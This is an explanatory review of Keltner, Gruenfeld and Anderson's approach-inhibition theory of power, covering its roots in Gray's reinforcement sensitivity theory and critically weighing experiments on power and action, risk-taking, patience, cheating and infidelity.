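# Does Power Disinhibit? The Approach-Inhibition Theory and Whether Restraint Depends on Threat

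## What does the approach-inhibition theory say?

The approach-inhibition theory of power is a social psychology theory about how having or lacking power affects people. Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson published it in 2003. They proposed that power activates the motivation to pursue rewards, and that a lack of power activates a different system, which halts behavior and makes people alert to threats. From this they predicted that powerful people feel better, think less carefully, act more readily and break more social rules. Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, called it the dominant paradigm in the previous decade's research on power.

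If powerlessness holds people back because it exposes them to punishment, then some apparently good behavior may come from fear and may disappear when the fear does. Whether that follows depends a good deal on the theory's definitions of "power" and "inhibition", which are less straightforward than they look.

### What counts as power

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson define power as a person's "relative capacity to modify others' states by providing or withholding resources or administering punishments" (quoted in Brauer and Bourhis, 2006, *Social power*). "Relative" means that power exists only between people. A shift supervisor, for example, has power over the night staff but not over the plant's owner. "Capacity" means that the supervisor has this power even without ever rewarding or punishing anyone.

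The approach-inhibition paper distinguishes power from status, authority and dominance, according to Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*. Status is the respect that other people grant someone, authority is power that comes with an institutional role, and dominance is behavior aimed at getting power. These often occur together, but they don't have to. A retired surgeon may have high status in the hospital but no say over anybody's job. A blackmailer has power without respect or an official role. A new hire who talks over everyone in meetings is being dominant but may well have no power.

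Brauer and Bourhis describe experiments on groups that researchers created for the purpose, in which power, status and group size each had a separate effect on how members treated the other group. So if an experimenter gives someone a title, public respect and control of the budget all at once, nobody can tell which of them changed the person's behavior.

Other papers include freedom in the definition of power. *From Power to Action* (Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee, 2003) defines power as the ability to control resources "without social interference". *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power* (Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues, 2008) defines it as a person's perceived capacity to change others' states, together with the freedom that the person believes he or she has to do it. These definitions cause a problem because the theory's first claim is that power brings freedom. If power already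 means freedom from interference, that claim is true by definition and no experiment could count against it. The theory's own 2003 definition is better in this respect, because it allows for someone who has a huge capacity to reward and punish while others watch closely and can hit back, and it leaves open how such a person behaves.

The 2008 wording also treats power as a feeling rather than a position. Psychologists call the feeling of being able to influence others the *sense of power*. It usually matches a person's position, but some managers feel helpless, and some assistants know they have a lot of influence.

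### Gray's approach and inhibition systems

The theory's psychological mechanisms come from the work of Jeffrey Gray, a British psychologist who studied the biology of anxiety, partly through the drugs that relieve it. Gray's reinforcement sensitivity theory attributes motivation to separate brain systems. People differ in how strongly each system reacts, and those differences show up as personality.

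The *approach system* (behavioral approach system, or BAS) depends on the brain's dopamine pathways. It responds to rewards and opportunities and drives action toward them. The *inhibition system* (behavioral inhibition system, or BIS) involves the hippocampus and the neighboring septal area. It stops whatever the animal is doing and raises its vigilance. Gray kept this part of the theory throughout, but the account of what triggers the inhibition system changed.

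In the 1982 version of reinforcement sensitivity theory, signals of punishment activate the behavioral inhibition system. For example, if a rat has learned that a tone comes before a shock and hears the tone while pressing a lever for food, it stops pressing and looks around. The absence of an expected reward can have the same effect, according to *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory* (Dickison, Neo and colleagues, 2026). The shock itself would activate a different system. *Bridging Classical and Revised Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory Research* (Espinoza Oyarce, Burns and colleagues, 2021) describes a fight-flight system that reacted to pain and played a secondary part in the older theory.

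In 2000 Gray and Neil McNaughton revised the scheme. They assigned all threats, learned or not, to an enlarged *fight-flight-freeze system*, and gave the inhibition system the new role of resolving conflicts between motives. *A new measure for the revised reinforcement sensitivity theory* (Reuter, Cooper and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a rodent in an enclosure that smells of cat. The animal can smell a cat but can't see one, so it creeps forward and scans for danger instead of fleeing or carrying on as usual. If it finds no cat, the approach system takes over and the animal looks for food. If it does find one, it fights, flees or freezes.

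| System | What triggers it, 1982 version | What triggers it, 2000 version |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Learned signals of reward | Anything rewarding, learned or not |
| Inhibition | Learned signals of punishment, or of a reward that fails to come | Conflict between goals |
| Fight-flight (from 2000, fight-flight-freeze) | Pain and other unlearned punishments | Anything threatening, learned or not |

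The revision separates fear from anxiety. Fear gets an animal away from danger, while anxiety arises when the animal has some reason to approach a danger or can't tell whether any danger exists. In the older version, threat is the standard cause of inhibition, but in the revision a choice between two attractive options can cause it too. Someone weighing two good job offers, for example, may hesitate with nothing to be afraid of.

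Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson built on the older version. Anicich (2016), in *The Psychological Experience of Middle-Power in Social Hierarchies*, checked the publication record and found that they submitted their paper in 1999, a year before the revision appeared. A working paper by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2000), in *Power, Approach and Inhibition*, already has the main argument in place. Dates alone wouldn't settle it, since the authors had until 2003 to update the text. Their wording does, though. They have threat and punishment activating inhibition directly, and Anicich counts ten mentions of anxiety and six of fear in connection with low-power people, with no distinction between the two. (Later writers can blur this. Guinote cites the 2000 book for the inhibition system and then describes a system that responds to threat and punishment, which is the 1982 idea.)

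### From power to behavior

According to the theory, people with power are surrounded by rewards, such as money, praise and the cooperation of others. They also have more freedom, because fewer people can get in their way. Rewards and freedom activate the approach system. People without power depend on others who can punish them, so they face more threats and constraints, which activate the inhibition system. The theory also draws on the psychologist Tory Higgins's distinction between focusing on making gains and focusing on avoiding losses.

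The theory predicts that power disinhibits people less when they must answer for their decisions or when they sit at the top of an unstable hierarchy. It leaves open whether powerful people act freely because their approach system is more active or because their inhibition system is less active, and researchers later disagreed about this.

The authors derived twelve propositions from the chain and broke these down into twenty-nine hypotheses. The first ten propositions come in pairs, one on high power and one on low. Suppose Dana heads a department, sets the raises and can fire people. Omar joined a year ago and reports to Dana. On Monday morning they meet with six colleagues to discuss the budget.

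**Affect (propositions 1 and 2).** Having more power makes people feel and express more positive emotion, and having less makes them feel and express more negative emotion. Dana comes in cheerful and shows it, while Omar has been uneasy since Sunday night.

**Attention (3 to 6).** Power makes people more sensitive to rewards (3), and lacking it makes them more sensitive to threat and punishment (4). Power also increases the tendency to see others as a means to one's own ends (5), and lacking it increases the tendency to see oneself as a means to other people's ends (6). When the accountant mentions a surplus, Dana immediately thinks of a project to spend it on, and sees Omar as someone who is good with spreadsheets. Omar has noticed Dana frowning at page three and is wondering how to be useful.

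**Cognition (7 and 8).** Power makes thinking about other people more automatic, and a lack of power makes it more controlled, or slower and more deliberate. Dana judges a proposal from the sales team in seconds, based on a general view of salespeople. Omar is working out what Dana wants to hear, who agrees with whom, and how people would react to each possible answer. The evidence cited for this pair includes research on the US Supreme Court. According to Psych Safety, justices who wrote for a minority reasoned in a more complex way than justices who wrote for a unanimous court. That fits the theory, but a justice in the minority has an opposing opinion to answer and a unanimous court has none, which alone might explain the difference.

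**Behavior (9 to 12).** These four carry most of the weight in any argument about restraint, so their exact content matters:

- Proposition 9: people with elevated power are more likely to show "approach-related behavior", meaning action toward a reward or a goal.
- Proposition 10: people with reduced power show more "behavioral inhibition", so they hold back more of what they might otherwise do.
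- Proposition 11: with elevated power, a person's social behavior becomes more consistent and coherent, that is, more alike from one situation to the next.
- Proposition 12: "socially inappropriate behavior" becomes more likely as power rises.

Dana speaks first, proposes two new hires and pushes for a decision (9). Omar has found an error in the figures but keeps quiet about it (10). Dana is blunt by temperament and acts the same way here as with clients or at home, whereas Omar is blunt with friends but mild in this room (11). Dana also interrupts, reads messages while others are talking and teases a colleague a little too hard (12).

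Proposition 11 seems to clash with Brauer and Bourhis's finding that powerful people behave more variably than powerless ones. The two are compatible if the variation lies between people. Ten department heads who follow their own inclinations will each behave consistently from day to day but differ a lot from one another. Ten subordinates who follow the same social norms will behave much alike.

Propositions 9 and 12 are also different claims, though they are easy to confuse. Psychologists use *disinhibition* to mean the weakening of whatever normally holds a response back, and the response may be a good one. Dana's two hires may be what the department needs, while Omar's silence about the error will cost it money. Only proposition 12 predicts that the disinhibited behavior will tend to offend, and "socially inappropriate" covers bad table manners as well as cruelty. None of the twelve propositions,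 as worded, concerns a person who holds back because the act itself seems wrong. They describe people who respond to rewards, threats and constraints, and leave open how such a conviction would affect someone like Dana.

Updating the theory to Gray's revised version changes the prediction for Omar but not for Dana, since the revision did little to the approach system. Anicich argues that a boss who can punish is a plain threat, so Omar's fight-flight-freeze system should be the active one. Omar would then feel fear and defer out of habit, without much thought, which is roughly the opposite of proposition 8. The anxious, careful thinker would be someone in between, such as a team leader who takes orders from Dana, gives orders to Omar, and has to switch between the two roles all day. Anicich points to a survey of 21,859 full-time employees in which supervisors and managers reported more anxiety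 than the workers below them and the owners above them. This pattern fits the argument, but people in the middle may be anxious for other reasons, such as long hours, and self-reported anxiety is not a direct measure of activity in a brain system.

### How researchers give people power, and how they measure it

The most direct way to test these claims is to assign people to roles that differ in power. Galinsky and colleagues, following an earlier procedure by Anderson and Jennifer Berdahl, had participants fill in a "leadership questionnaire" and then told one person in each group that their answers showed a talent for managing, though they had actually chosen that person at random. The manager would direct the others in building something out of Lego, evaluate them in private and decide how to split a $15 bonus. The subordinates would have no say in any of it. The groups never built anything,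 because the experimenters only wanted participants to hold these roles while they did something else. When asked afterwards how much power they had had, on a scale from 0 to 6, managers averaged 5.2 and subordinates 1.4, so participants did perceive the difference in power.

Galinsky and colleagues acknowledge that assigning someone a role can affect their behavior for reasons other than power. A manager may act decisively because managers are supposed to, or choose hastily because planning the Lego task takes up attention.

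In the *recall prime*, people write about their own past. One group recalls "a particular incident in which you had power over another individual or individuals", while the other recalls an incident in which someone else had power over them. The instructions define power as controlling whether another person gets something he or she wants, or being in a position to evaluate that person. Everyone gets 19 lines for the story and then does a task that appears unrelated.

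The recall method is inexpensive and avoids the problem of roles, but it skips the theory's first step, because writing about last summer's job as a camp counselor gives nobody resources and removes no constraints. Galinsky and colleagues reply that the habits of mind that go with power are stored in memory, so recalling the experience reactivates them. That may be true, but it is an additional hypothesis, and a recall experiment tests it together with the original theory. The stories also differ in other ways. In two of Galinsky and colleagues' experiments, independent readers found more action in the high-power stories than in the low-power ones, though the researchers checked whether this could explain their results and concluded that it could not.

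Either method needs a *control condition*, a comparison group with neither high nor low power. Without one, a difference between managers and subordinates could mean that power made the managers less inhibited or that subordination made the subordinates more cautious. In the Lego experiment, participants played a hand of simulated blackjack and chose whether to take another card. Twelve of 13 managers took it, compared with 11 of 19 subordinates. Among 17 other people who had no role, 59% took it, almost the same share as among the subordinates, which suggests that the managers were the ones who had changed. But the groups were tiny, and the researchers tested the 17 at a different time, so participants were not randomly assigned across all three groups. In a later experiment, the researchers included a control group from the start and asked its members to write about what they had done the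 day before.

Some researchers measure power instead of creating it. The Personal Sense of Power Scale asks people how much influence they feel they have. Others compare people in real positions, such as managers and their employees. *Avoidant authority* (Shortland, McCusker and colleagues, 2023) combined methods. It gave 234 US Army soldiers a series of emergencies, told them in each case that they were acting as a battalion commander or a lower-ranking company commander, and then had them rate their power in the situation from 0 to 100. The average rating was 79. The label "low power" can mislead, because in this experiment it meant a somewhat smaller command, which is far from Omar's position. Guinote judges that the various ways of manipulating power generally have similar effects.

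The approach and inhibition systems are harder to measure than power is. Researchers most often use the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire that Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994, before Gray revised his theory. Espinoza Oyarce and colleagues analyzed answers from a cohort of 7,485 Australians and found that two of the seven inhibition items, both about fear, formed a separate group. The revised theory assigns fear to a different system. Dickison and colleagues, who include McNaughton, point out that the inhibition scale has no items about inhibited behavior and shares 80% of its variance with a standard measure of anxiety. In their view, it measures worry. So if a study finds that powerful people score lower on "BIS", the safest reading is that they worry less.

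Figures like that 80% come from *correlations*. A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. Its square is the share of variation they have in common, so an r of 0.3 means only 9% shared variation. The worry scale's 80% corresponds to an r of about 0.89, which is very high for two questionnaires.

A correlation between power and approach does not show that power causes approach. In their 2008 article, Keltner and colleagues describe a study of a fraternity and a sorority in which the more outgoing members gained more power in their peers' eyes as the hierarchy formed. Outgoing people are already high in approach. If they are also more likely to gain power, powerful people will be more approach-driven on average even if power has no effect on anyone. Randomly assigning people to roles removes this explanation, because personality then has no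 influence on who gets power. When Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson proposed their theory, most of the research linking power to approach was correlational, as Galinsky and colleagues pointed out the same year.

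## Are the powerful more impulsive and readier to take risks?

People call someone "impulsive" for several different reasons. If Dana, a department head, signs a contract within minutes of seeing it, Dana may decide faster than most people, accept a risk that others would turn down, or know the contract is a mistake but give in to wanting it. Proposition 9 of the approach-inhibition theory, that powerful people are more likely to act toward a reward or goal, fits the fast decision best. It is less closely connected to risk, and it doesn't imply that powerful people have poor self-control. The evidence also differs a lot between these three readings.

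### Acting sooner

Galinsky and colleagues expected power to produce action partly because powerful people deliberate less. They thought that people who spend a long time weighing pros and cons often end up doing nothing.

In their blackjack experiment, the "managers" and "subordinates", 32 students and university staff in all, sat in separate cubicles and played what the experimenter described as a pretest for a future study. Each participant held cards worth 16, and the dealer was showing a ten. In blackjack the player tries to finish closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. A player with 16 who draws any card from six to king, 8 of the 13 ranks, loses immediately. But the dealer has to keep drawing until reaching at least 17, so a player who stops at 16 can win only if the dealer goes over 21. The player will probably lose either way, but taking a card gives better odds.

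More than two thirds of professional blackjack players nevertheless decline the card in this position. The psychologists Dale Miller and Brian Taylor suggested that players expect to feel more regret if they go over 21 themselves than if the dealer outscores them. So the managers, nearly all of whom took a card, played better than most professionals. They weren't taking a bigger gamble, because both choices put the same hand at stake and taking a card wins more often. The experiment measured willingness to act when acting is uncomfortable, rather than recklessness.

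It also measured this in very few people. The p-value for the difference between managers and subordinates was .04. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if power actually had no effect, and psychologists conventionally call anything below .05 "significant". If one more manager had declined the card, the p-value would have been about .11. Galinsky and colleagues also report that 12 of 13 managers took a card, but their test statistic for managers against subordinates matches 11 of 12, while the one for managers against the control group matches 12 of 13. This is probably a slip over a single participant, which wouldn't matter in a large study but can matter in one this small.

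The second experiment, with 66 undergraduates, used the recall prime instead of assigned roles. After writing the essay, each student went alone to do paperwork in another room, where a fan on the table was blowing straight at the chair. Nobody had told the students what the fan was for or whether they could touch it. A hidden camera recorded what they did, and a coder who didn't know which essay each student had written noted whether the student moved the fan, turned it off or unplugged it.

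The researchers dropped seven students, mostly because nobody had switched on a video recorder or because of procedural mistakes, which left 59. Of the 26 who had recalled having power, 18 (69%) did something about the fan, compared with 14 of the 33 (42%) who had recalled lacking it. The p-value was again .04, and with one fewer active student in the high-power group it would have been about .08. The gap was 27 percentage points, but with groups of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 points to 51. If the true gap were 27 points, another experiment with the same number of students would have only a slightly better than even chance of finding a significant difference.

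The fan experiment has some other complications:

- The essay was only half of the manipulation. The first task in the room with the fan was about lottery tickets for a $300 restaurant coupon. Students in the high-power group decided how to divide the tickets between themselves and another participant, while students in the low-power group guessed how somebody else would divide them. So the high-power students had a little real power at the time, and the result doesn't show what recalling power does by itself. (Whether recall primes work reliably at all is a separate problem.)
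- There was no control condition, so nobody can tell which of the two groups the essays changed.
- The high-power essays described more action, which might have put students in an active frame of mind regardless of power. Galinsky and colleagues checked this by using two ratings of each essay, one for how much power the writer had and one for how much action it described, to predict who would touch the fan. More power in the essay went with acting on the fan. More action in the essay went with leaving it alone, and quite strongly. That counts against the alternative explanation, but it is also a strange result, and the researchers don't explain it.
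- Men seemed to respond to the manipulation more than women did, but only four men were in the high-power group. In the blackjack experiment the pattern leaned the other way. With numbers like these, neither pattern deserves much weight.

The fan experiment comes closer than blackjack to the question of restraint, because the students had a reason to act and some reason to think they shouldn't. But the reason to hold back was weak, since turning off a fan in an empty room hurts nobody, and a student who left it on out of uncertainty wasn't being considerate to anyone. In a third experiment, Galinsky and colleagues found that recalling power increased action even when the action was generous, so the students weren't acting only for their own benefit.

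The best evidence against a general link between power and action comes from a study in which Shortland and colleagues put US soldiers through simulated emergencies, most of which offered only bad options. The soldiers found the decisions harder and were more likely to avoid making them when they held the higher command. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the fan and blackjack experiments, and the study had about four times as many participants as the fan experiment.

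The results may differ because some participants had more to gain by acting than others. A student with a cold fan blowing in their face can fix the problem in a second. The theory's approach system responds to rewards, and a commander choosing which of two units to leave without support has no reward to move toward. A higher command also brings more responsibility for whoever gets hurt. Galinsky and colleagues also suggested that people may learn to connect power with action because they grow up seeing powerful people rewarded for acting. They inferred that power should lead to inaction in a culture that punishes powerful people for acting. An army may be somewhat like such a culture for an officer whose order could get people killed.

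Some evidence supports the claim that power makes people quicker to act, at least when the action is easy and its benefit is obvious. The evidence is weaker than the title *From Power to Action* suggests, and it doesn't extend to every kind of decision.

### Accepting more risk

In five studies reported in *Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), Cameron Anderson, who proposed the approach-inhibition theory with two colleagues, and Adam Galinsky tested the prediction that power makes people readier to take risks. The opposite is also plausible, and some psychologists had argued for it. They reasoned that powerful people have a position to protect and so should be cautious, while people with little power may have little to lose and might gamble to get out of a bad position.

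The first two studies, described in a press release on Newswise, were about how people see risks. In Study 1, participants estimated how likely various good and bad things were to happen to them. Those with a higher sense of power were more optimistic about enjoying their job after graduation and about avoiding gum disease. This optimism could be accurate, since people who feel influential may have better job prospects and dental care. But they were also more optimistic about avoiding turbulence on a plane, which influence over other people can't prevent. In Study 2, Anderson and Galinsky put some participants in a high-power frame of mind and others in a low-power one, then asked about dangers in the world at large, such as floods, fires and heart disease. The high-power group gave more optimistic estimates. Because the experimenters had produced the difference in mindset, better prospects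 or dental care can't explain this result.

The other three studies looked at choices. In Study 3, the researchers brought the idea of power to mind without participants noticing, then asked them what a large car manufacturer should do when it had to close plants and lay off workers. A typical problem offers a plan that is certain to save one plant out of three, and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all three and a two-in-three chance of saving none. Both plans save the same number of plants on average, so the choice depends on willingness to take risks. Researchers can describe the same plans in terms of plants saved or plants lost, and people usually gamble more when they are thinking about losses. Anderson and Galinsky found that power and the gain-or-loss wording each had its own effect on the choice. The high-power group chose the riskier option more often than either the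 low-power group or a neutral group, which suggests that the idea of power increased risk-taking, and not just that the idea of powerlessness reduced it.

In Study 4, researchers described a situation to students and asked how likely they would be to have sex without a condom in it. Those in a high-power mindset saw less danger and were more willing. This is the most vivid of the five results, but what students say they would do in an imagined situation is weak evidence of what they actually do.

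In Study 5, pairs of students negotiated face to face, one as a job candidate and the other as a recruiter. Students who felt more powerful revealed more about their own interests. Anderson and Galinsky count this as risk-taking because the other side can exploit the information. Sharing it can also help both sides. If the candidate admits to caring more about location than salary, and the recruiter doesn't mind where the candidate works, they can agree on a deal that suits them both. Anderson told Newswise that feeling powerless can hurt a negotiator for this reason, while someone who feels far stronger than the opponent may give away everything and "get taken to the cleaners". The researchers measured the sense of power instead of assigning it, so some of the link might exist because certain students were already more open or more experienced.

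Across the studies, Anderson and Galinsky found that optimism about the risks accounted for the effect of power on risk-taking, and that participants' belief in their own abilities did not. Powerful people may therefore take more risks without liking risk any more than others do. Suppose Dana and Omar are each considering a project that would earn the department $100,000 if it worked and lose $50,000 if it failed. On average, the project makes money if its chance of success is above one in three. Dana puts the chance at 50% and expects a gain of $25,000. Omar puts it at 25% and expects a loss of $12,500. Dana goes ahead and Omar doesn't, but they may dislike risk equally and differ only in their estimates of the odds.

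On this account, power makes danger look smaller rather than giving people a taste for it. If so, power could weaken threat-based restraint (holding back for fear of the consequences) even in people who are as exposed to punishment as ever. Someone who expects a 5% chance of getting caught will be harder to deter than someone who expects 50%, even if the penalty and the true odds are the same for both. Anderson's example was Bill Clinton, whose affair with Monica Lewinsky was in the news when the research began. Anderson described Clinton as feeling so powerful that he was "totally blind" to the possibility of getting caught. That is a guess about one man's state of mind, but it shows what the theory would mean outside a laboratory.

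The three experiments in *Illusory Control* point to a possible source of the optimism. People who had recalled having power, and people whom the researchers had made managers, believed they could control outcomes that were beyond their control. This belief helped to explain why they were more optimistic and more inclined to act. The result need not conflict with Anderson and Galinsky's finding that belief in one's own abilities didn't matter, because a person can have an ordinary opinion of their abilities and still feel that things will go the right way, like a gambler who blows on the dice.

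Both explanations rest on *mediation* analysis, a statistical method for checking whether one variable affects another through a third. Its well-known weakness is that when experimenters assign power but only measure optimism, they can't tell whether optimism came before the choice. A student who has already decided to skip the condom has a motive to rate the danger as low. A better test would change people's optimism directly and see whether their willingness to take risks changed with it.

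The evidence for greater risk-taking is broader than the evidence for quicker action, because it covers several kinds of decision and includes some options that really were riskier. Most of it still concerns students making choices with small or imaginary consequences. Anderson and Galinsky also found that power had a weaker effect on risk-taking when the powerful person felt responsible. This exception is significant because real positions of power often come with responsibility, which is usually absent when participants write an essay about a past experience. People whose power is insecure complicate the findings further, because they have a position to lose.

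### Patience and self-control

If power made people impulsive in the everyday sense, powerful people should take whatever reward comes soonest. Psychologists measure this tendency by offering people a smaller amount of money now or a larger amount later. *Temporal discounting* means treating a reward as worth less the longer one has to wait for it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Powerful People Are Looking Out For Their Future Selves* gives the example of choosing between $120 today and $154 in a year. Waiting earns about 28% interest, far more than a savings account does, yet many people take the $120.

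*Power and reduced temporal discounting* (2013), by Priyanka Joshi and Nathanael Fast, reports four studies of how power affects choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. In the first, they randomly assigned people to be a team's manager or one of its workers. The managers were less likely than the workers to discount the later reward. Joshi and Fast argue that people usually feel somewhat disconnected from the person they will be in a year, so saving for that person is a bit like giving money to a stranger, and that power strengthens the connection.

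Outside the laboratory, powerful people may be more patient simply because they have more money. Omar may need the $120 for rent, while Dana can afford to wait. The same problem affects another of Joshi and Fast's studies, a survey about lifetime savings. People with power at work tend to earn more, so they can save more whether or not they feel close to their future selves. In the role experiment, chance decided who became a manager, so differences in the participants' finances can't explain the result.

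Comparing managers with workers doesn't show which group changed, but that doesn't matter much for the question of impulsiveness, because either way the managers were not the ones grabbing the money.

Duan, Wu and Sun (2017), a different team, later got the same result. In *Do the Powerful Discount the Future Less?*, they report that power reduced temporal discounting in an experiment and in a survey of employees, and that they replicated the experiment in a third study. Like Joshi and Fast's survey, theirs can't separate power from income, but the experiments don't have that problem. Results from two teams are better support than results from one, though testing the same general idea with new participants and materials is a looser check than rerunning the original study exactly.

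People who feel powerful take more risks, yet they also wait longer for their money. The optimism that Anderson and Galinsky describe could explain both results without any change in how people feel about their future selves. Waiting a year is itself a gamble, because the experimenter might lose the paperwork, or the participant might move away or urgently need cash sooner. Someone who thinks that things generally turn out well will worry less about these risks and find the $154 more attractive. This is conjecture, and Joshi and Fast's explanation may also be right.

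The patience results pose another problem for the approach-inhibition theory, which holds that powerful people are more sensitive to rewards. Taking $120 today and holding out for $154 are both ways of pursuing a reward. If both choices count as "approach-related behavior", proposition 9 can't be wrong about this case and doesn't help predict which option powerful people will choose. To make a prediction, the theory would need to specify whether power makes sooner rewards or larger ones more attractive.

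Choosing between two sums of money is also not quite the same as exercising self-control. People fail at self-control when they give in to something they would, on reflection, prefer to resist, like a dieter who finishes the cake. Someone who takes $120 today may have no regrets. The discounting studies therefore count against the idea that power makes people shortsighted about money, but they tell us less about how powerful people behave when tempted. The blackjack and fan studies don't test resistance to temptation either, because taking the card was the better bet and the student who turned off the fan had no reason to regret it.

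Patience is also different from restraint toward other people. Someone who can wait a year for a larger sum can also wait a year for a better chance to ruin a rival. If Dana wants to push Omar out of the department, a stronger connection to the future might only make Dana plan it more carefully.

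## Do the powerful break more norms?

Proposition 12 of the approach-inhibition theory predicts that people behave inappropriately more often as their power rises. Researchers have looked for such behavior in many activities, from eating cookies to dividing money, but several of the best-known studies are about something other than breaking norms.

Directness, selfishness and norm-breaking are different, and power could make some of them more likely without affecting the rest. Suppose Dana, who is Omar's boss, tells him in front of the team that a report is no good. That is direct and perhaps unkind, but most workplaces allow it. If Dana takes the largest share of the bonus pool that company policy permits, that's selfish but within the rules. Charging a family dinner to the company is selfish and also breaks a rule. If Omar lies about where a colleague was on Friday afternoon to save the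 colleague's job, he breaks a norm but gets nothing for it.

### Cookies and teasing

The most famous evidence for proposition 12 is an unpublished study by Keltner and Ward, which the writer Michael Lewis described in a 2012 commencement speech. In Lewis's version, three students of the same sex sat in a room, and the researchers arbitrarily picked one to lead. The group discussed a hard moral question, such as what a university should do about cheating. Half an hour later, the researchers brought in four cookies. Everyone took one, and then the leader almost always ate the fourth, smacking their lips and getting crumbs on their shirt.

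Johnson (2021), in *Is the story of the fourth cookie true*, asked an online forum whether the story was accurate, and the replies gave reasons to doubt it. Keltner and Ward ran the study at the University of Wisconsin some time before 1996. The 2003 paper on the approach-inhibition theory cites an unpublished manuscript from 1998, but Ward had the records, Keltner lost touch with Ward, and the data are gone. Keltner has sometimes said there were four cookies and sometimes five. The number matters because many people think it rude to take the last cookie, and with five the leader could take a second and still leave one. In the 2003 paper's graph of how many cookies each group ate, high-power men ate fewer than low-power men, which contradicts the paper's text.

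Readers can check that the theory's authors cited the study and that their graph and text disagree, but not how many students took part, how much more the leaders ate, or how the researchers measured messy eating. Accounts of the study also differ. Gizmodo's *Cookie-Based Research Suggests Powerful People Are Sloppier Eaters* describes the students doing a menial task instead of debating ethics, and credits the study to a research center at Berkeley.

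A later experiment, *Legitimacy Crisis?*, did produce numbers, which two people quoted in the discussion Johnson started. Pairs of participants, one with more power than the other, shared three cookies. High-power participants ate an average of 1.03 cookies and low-power participants 0.68 (p = .03, in a sample of about 70). But the difference came from about 23 people whose roles the experimenters had left unexplained. In that group the averages were 1.27 and 0.45. Where the experimenters had given a reason for the roles, the averages were 0.90 and 0.77, a gap that chance could easily produce.

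These averages also suggest that the high-power participants behaved quite well. On average, they ate less than an equal share of the three cookies, which would be one and a half, and the average pair left more than one cookie on the plate. The experiment had the strength of assigning power, but it found that people with power were more ready to eat when food was in front of them. That fits proposition 9, about acting toward rewards, at least as well as proposition 12.

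Teasing is a better test of manners because it has a target. In 1998 Keltner and colleagues had senior members of a fraternity and new recruits tease one another. The senior members' teasing was more hostile. But the researchers didn't assign seniority, and fraternities tend to expect senior members to give recruits a hard time, so the hostile teasers may have been following the local norm instead of breaking one. Teasing may also help people gain power, much as being outgoing does. In their 2008 article, Keltner and colleagues list teasing and gossip among the behaviors that influence people's rank in a hierarchy.

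A 2008 study by Gian Gonzaga, Keltner and Ward looked at interactions between men and women, where a tease is even harder to classify. The same remark can be flirting or harassment depending on whether the other person welcomes it, and someone with little power may laugh even when they don't.

### Cheating and double standards

In *Power Increases Hypocrisy*, Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky (2010) tested whether power makes people stricter about other people's morals and laxer about their own. They define a hypocrite as someone who demands that others follow a rule and then breaks it, so a person who cheats and openly accepts cheating doesn't count.

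Stapel, who co-wrote the hypocrisy paper, later turned out to have invented data on a large scale. Levelt (2013), who chaired one of the investigating committees, reports that of 137 publications examined, 55 were fraudulent and another 10 showed serious evidence of fraud. The committee examined the hypocrisy paper and did not put it on its list of fraudulent work. It did find fraud in a different paper by Lammers and Stapel, on racial bias in legal decisions, for which Stapel had supposedly collected data from judges. Not finding fraud doesn't prove that the hypocrisy paper's data are sound, but it means that the paper deserves the same treatment as other small studies of its time.

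Participants had a chance to cheat in only the first of its five experiments. The researchers had 61 Dutch students recall having or lacking power. About half of the students then rolled two ten-sided dice in a private cubicle and reported a number from 0 to 99, which determined how many lottery tickets they would get for prizes of up to €100. Honest reports should average about 50. Students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (p = .04).

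This is norm-breaking for selfish reasons, and the experimenters assigned the state of mind, though they gave nobody actual power. But only about 30 students rolled the dice, roughly 15 in each group, so a couple of lucky rolls can change a group's average a good deal. The method also can't identify individual liars, because a student who reports 93 may well have rolled 93.

The other half of the students judged how acceptable it is to exaggerate travel expenses. The high-power students were stricter, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .08).

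In the next three experiments, 172 students rated how acceptable it would be to speed when late, leave some income off a tax return, or keep a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned. Some rated doing it themselves, and others rated another person doing it. In the speeding experiment, the researchers assigned students to be prime ministers or civil servants in a simulated bureaucracy. On a scale where 9 meant fully acceptable, prime ministers rated their own speeding 7.63 and another person's 6.33. Civil servants rated their own 7.23 and another person's 7.33.

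Most of this double standard came from judging others more strictly. The prime ministers were only 0.4 points more lenient about their own speeding than the civil servants were, but one point stricter about other people's. In the tax experiment, the gaps were about 0.7 and 1.1 points. Judging others more harshly doesn't break a norm, and nobody in these three experiments actually sped, dodged taxes or kept a bicycle.

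Some of the reported statistics also don't match the stated sample sizes. The paper gives a sample of 88 for the tax experiment, but the degrees of freedom in the main test (a number that depends on sample size) match a study with 72 participants. The bicycle experiment has a similar mismatch, but its reported effect size fits the stated sample of 42, so the mismatch is probably a misprint.

The fifth experiment, with 105 students, compared power that people felt they deserved with power they felt they didn't. Students who recalled legitimate power again seemed to excuse themselves more than they excused others (p = .06), while those who recalled illegitimate power were stricter with themselves (p = .01). Lammers and colleagues conclude that a feeling of entitlement, which usually comes with power, produces the hypocrisy. This is hard to reconcile with the cookie experiment, where power affected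 people only if nobody had justified it to them. Perhaps an unexplained role doesn't feel undeserved, or perhaps one of these results, both from small groups, is due to chance.

### Sex and infidelity

Lammers and Stapel also published *Power Increases Infidelity Among Men and Women* in 2011 with three other colleagues. The committee examined this paper too and did not list it as fraudulent. Infidelity is a clear case of norm-breaking, since it usually involves breaking a promise and lying about it. But "increases" is too strong a word because the paper relies on a survey. People in senior jobs may travel more, meet more people and have more money for hotels, so power might give them the opportunity for an affair without changing how they feel about having one. Confidence probably also leads some people to both promotions and affairs.

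Newer work on sex within couples gives a rather different picture of power. *Actor Power and Perceived Partner Power Differentially Relate to Sexual Behavior* (Overall, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies, with 995 participants in total, in which people in relationships between a man and a woman reported how much influence they had over their partner and how much their partner had over them. The two are slightly positively correlated, because in some couples both people listen to each other and in others neither does. Many earlier studies had treated them as opposites, so that more power for one partner meant less for the other.

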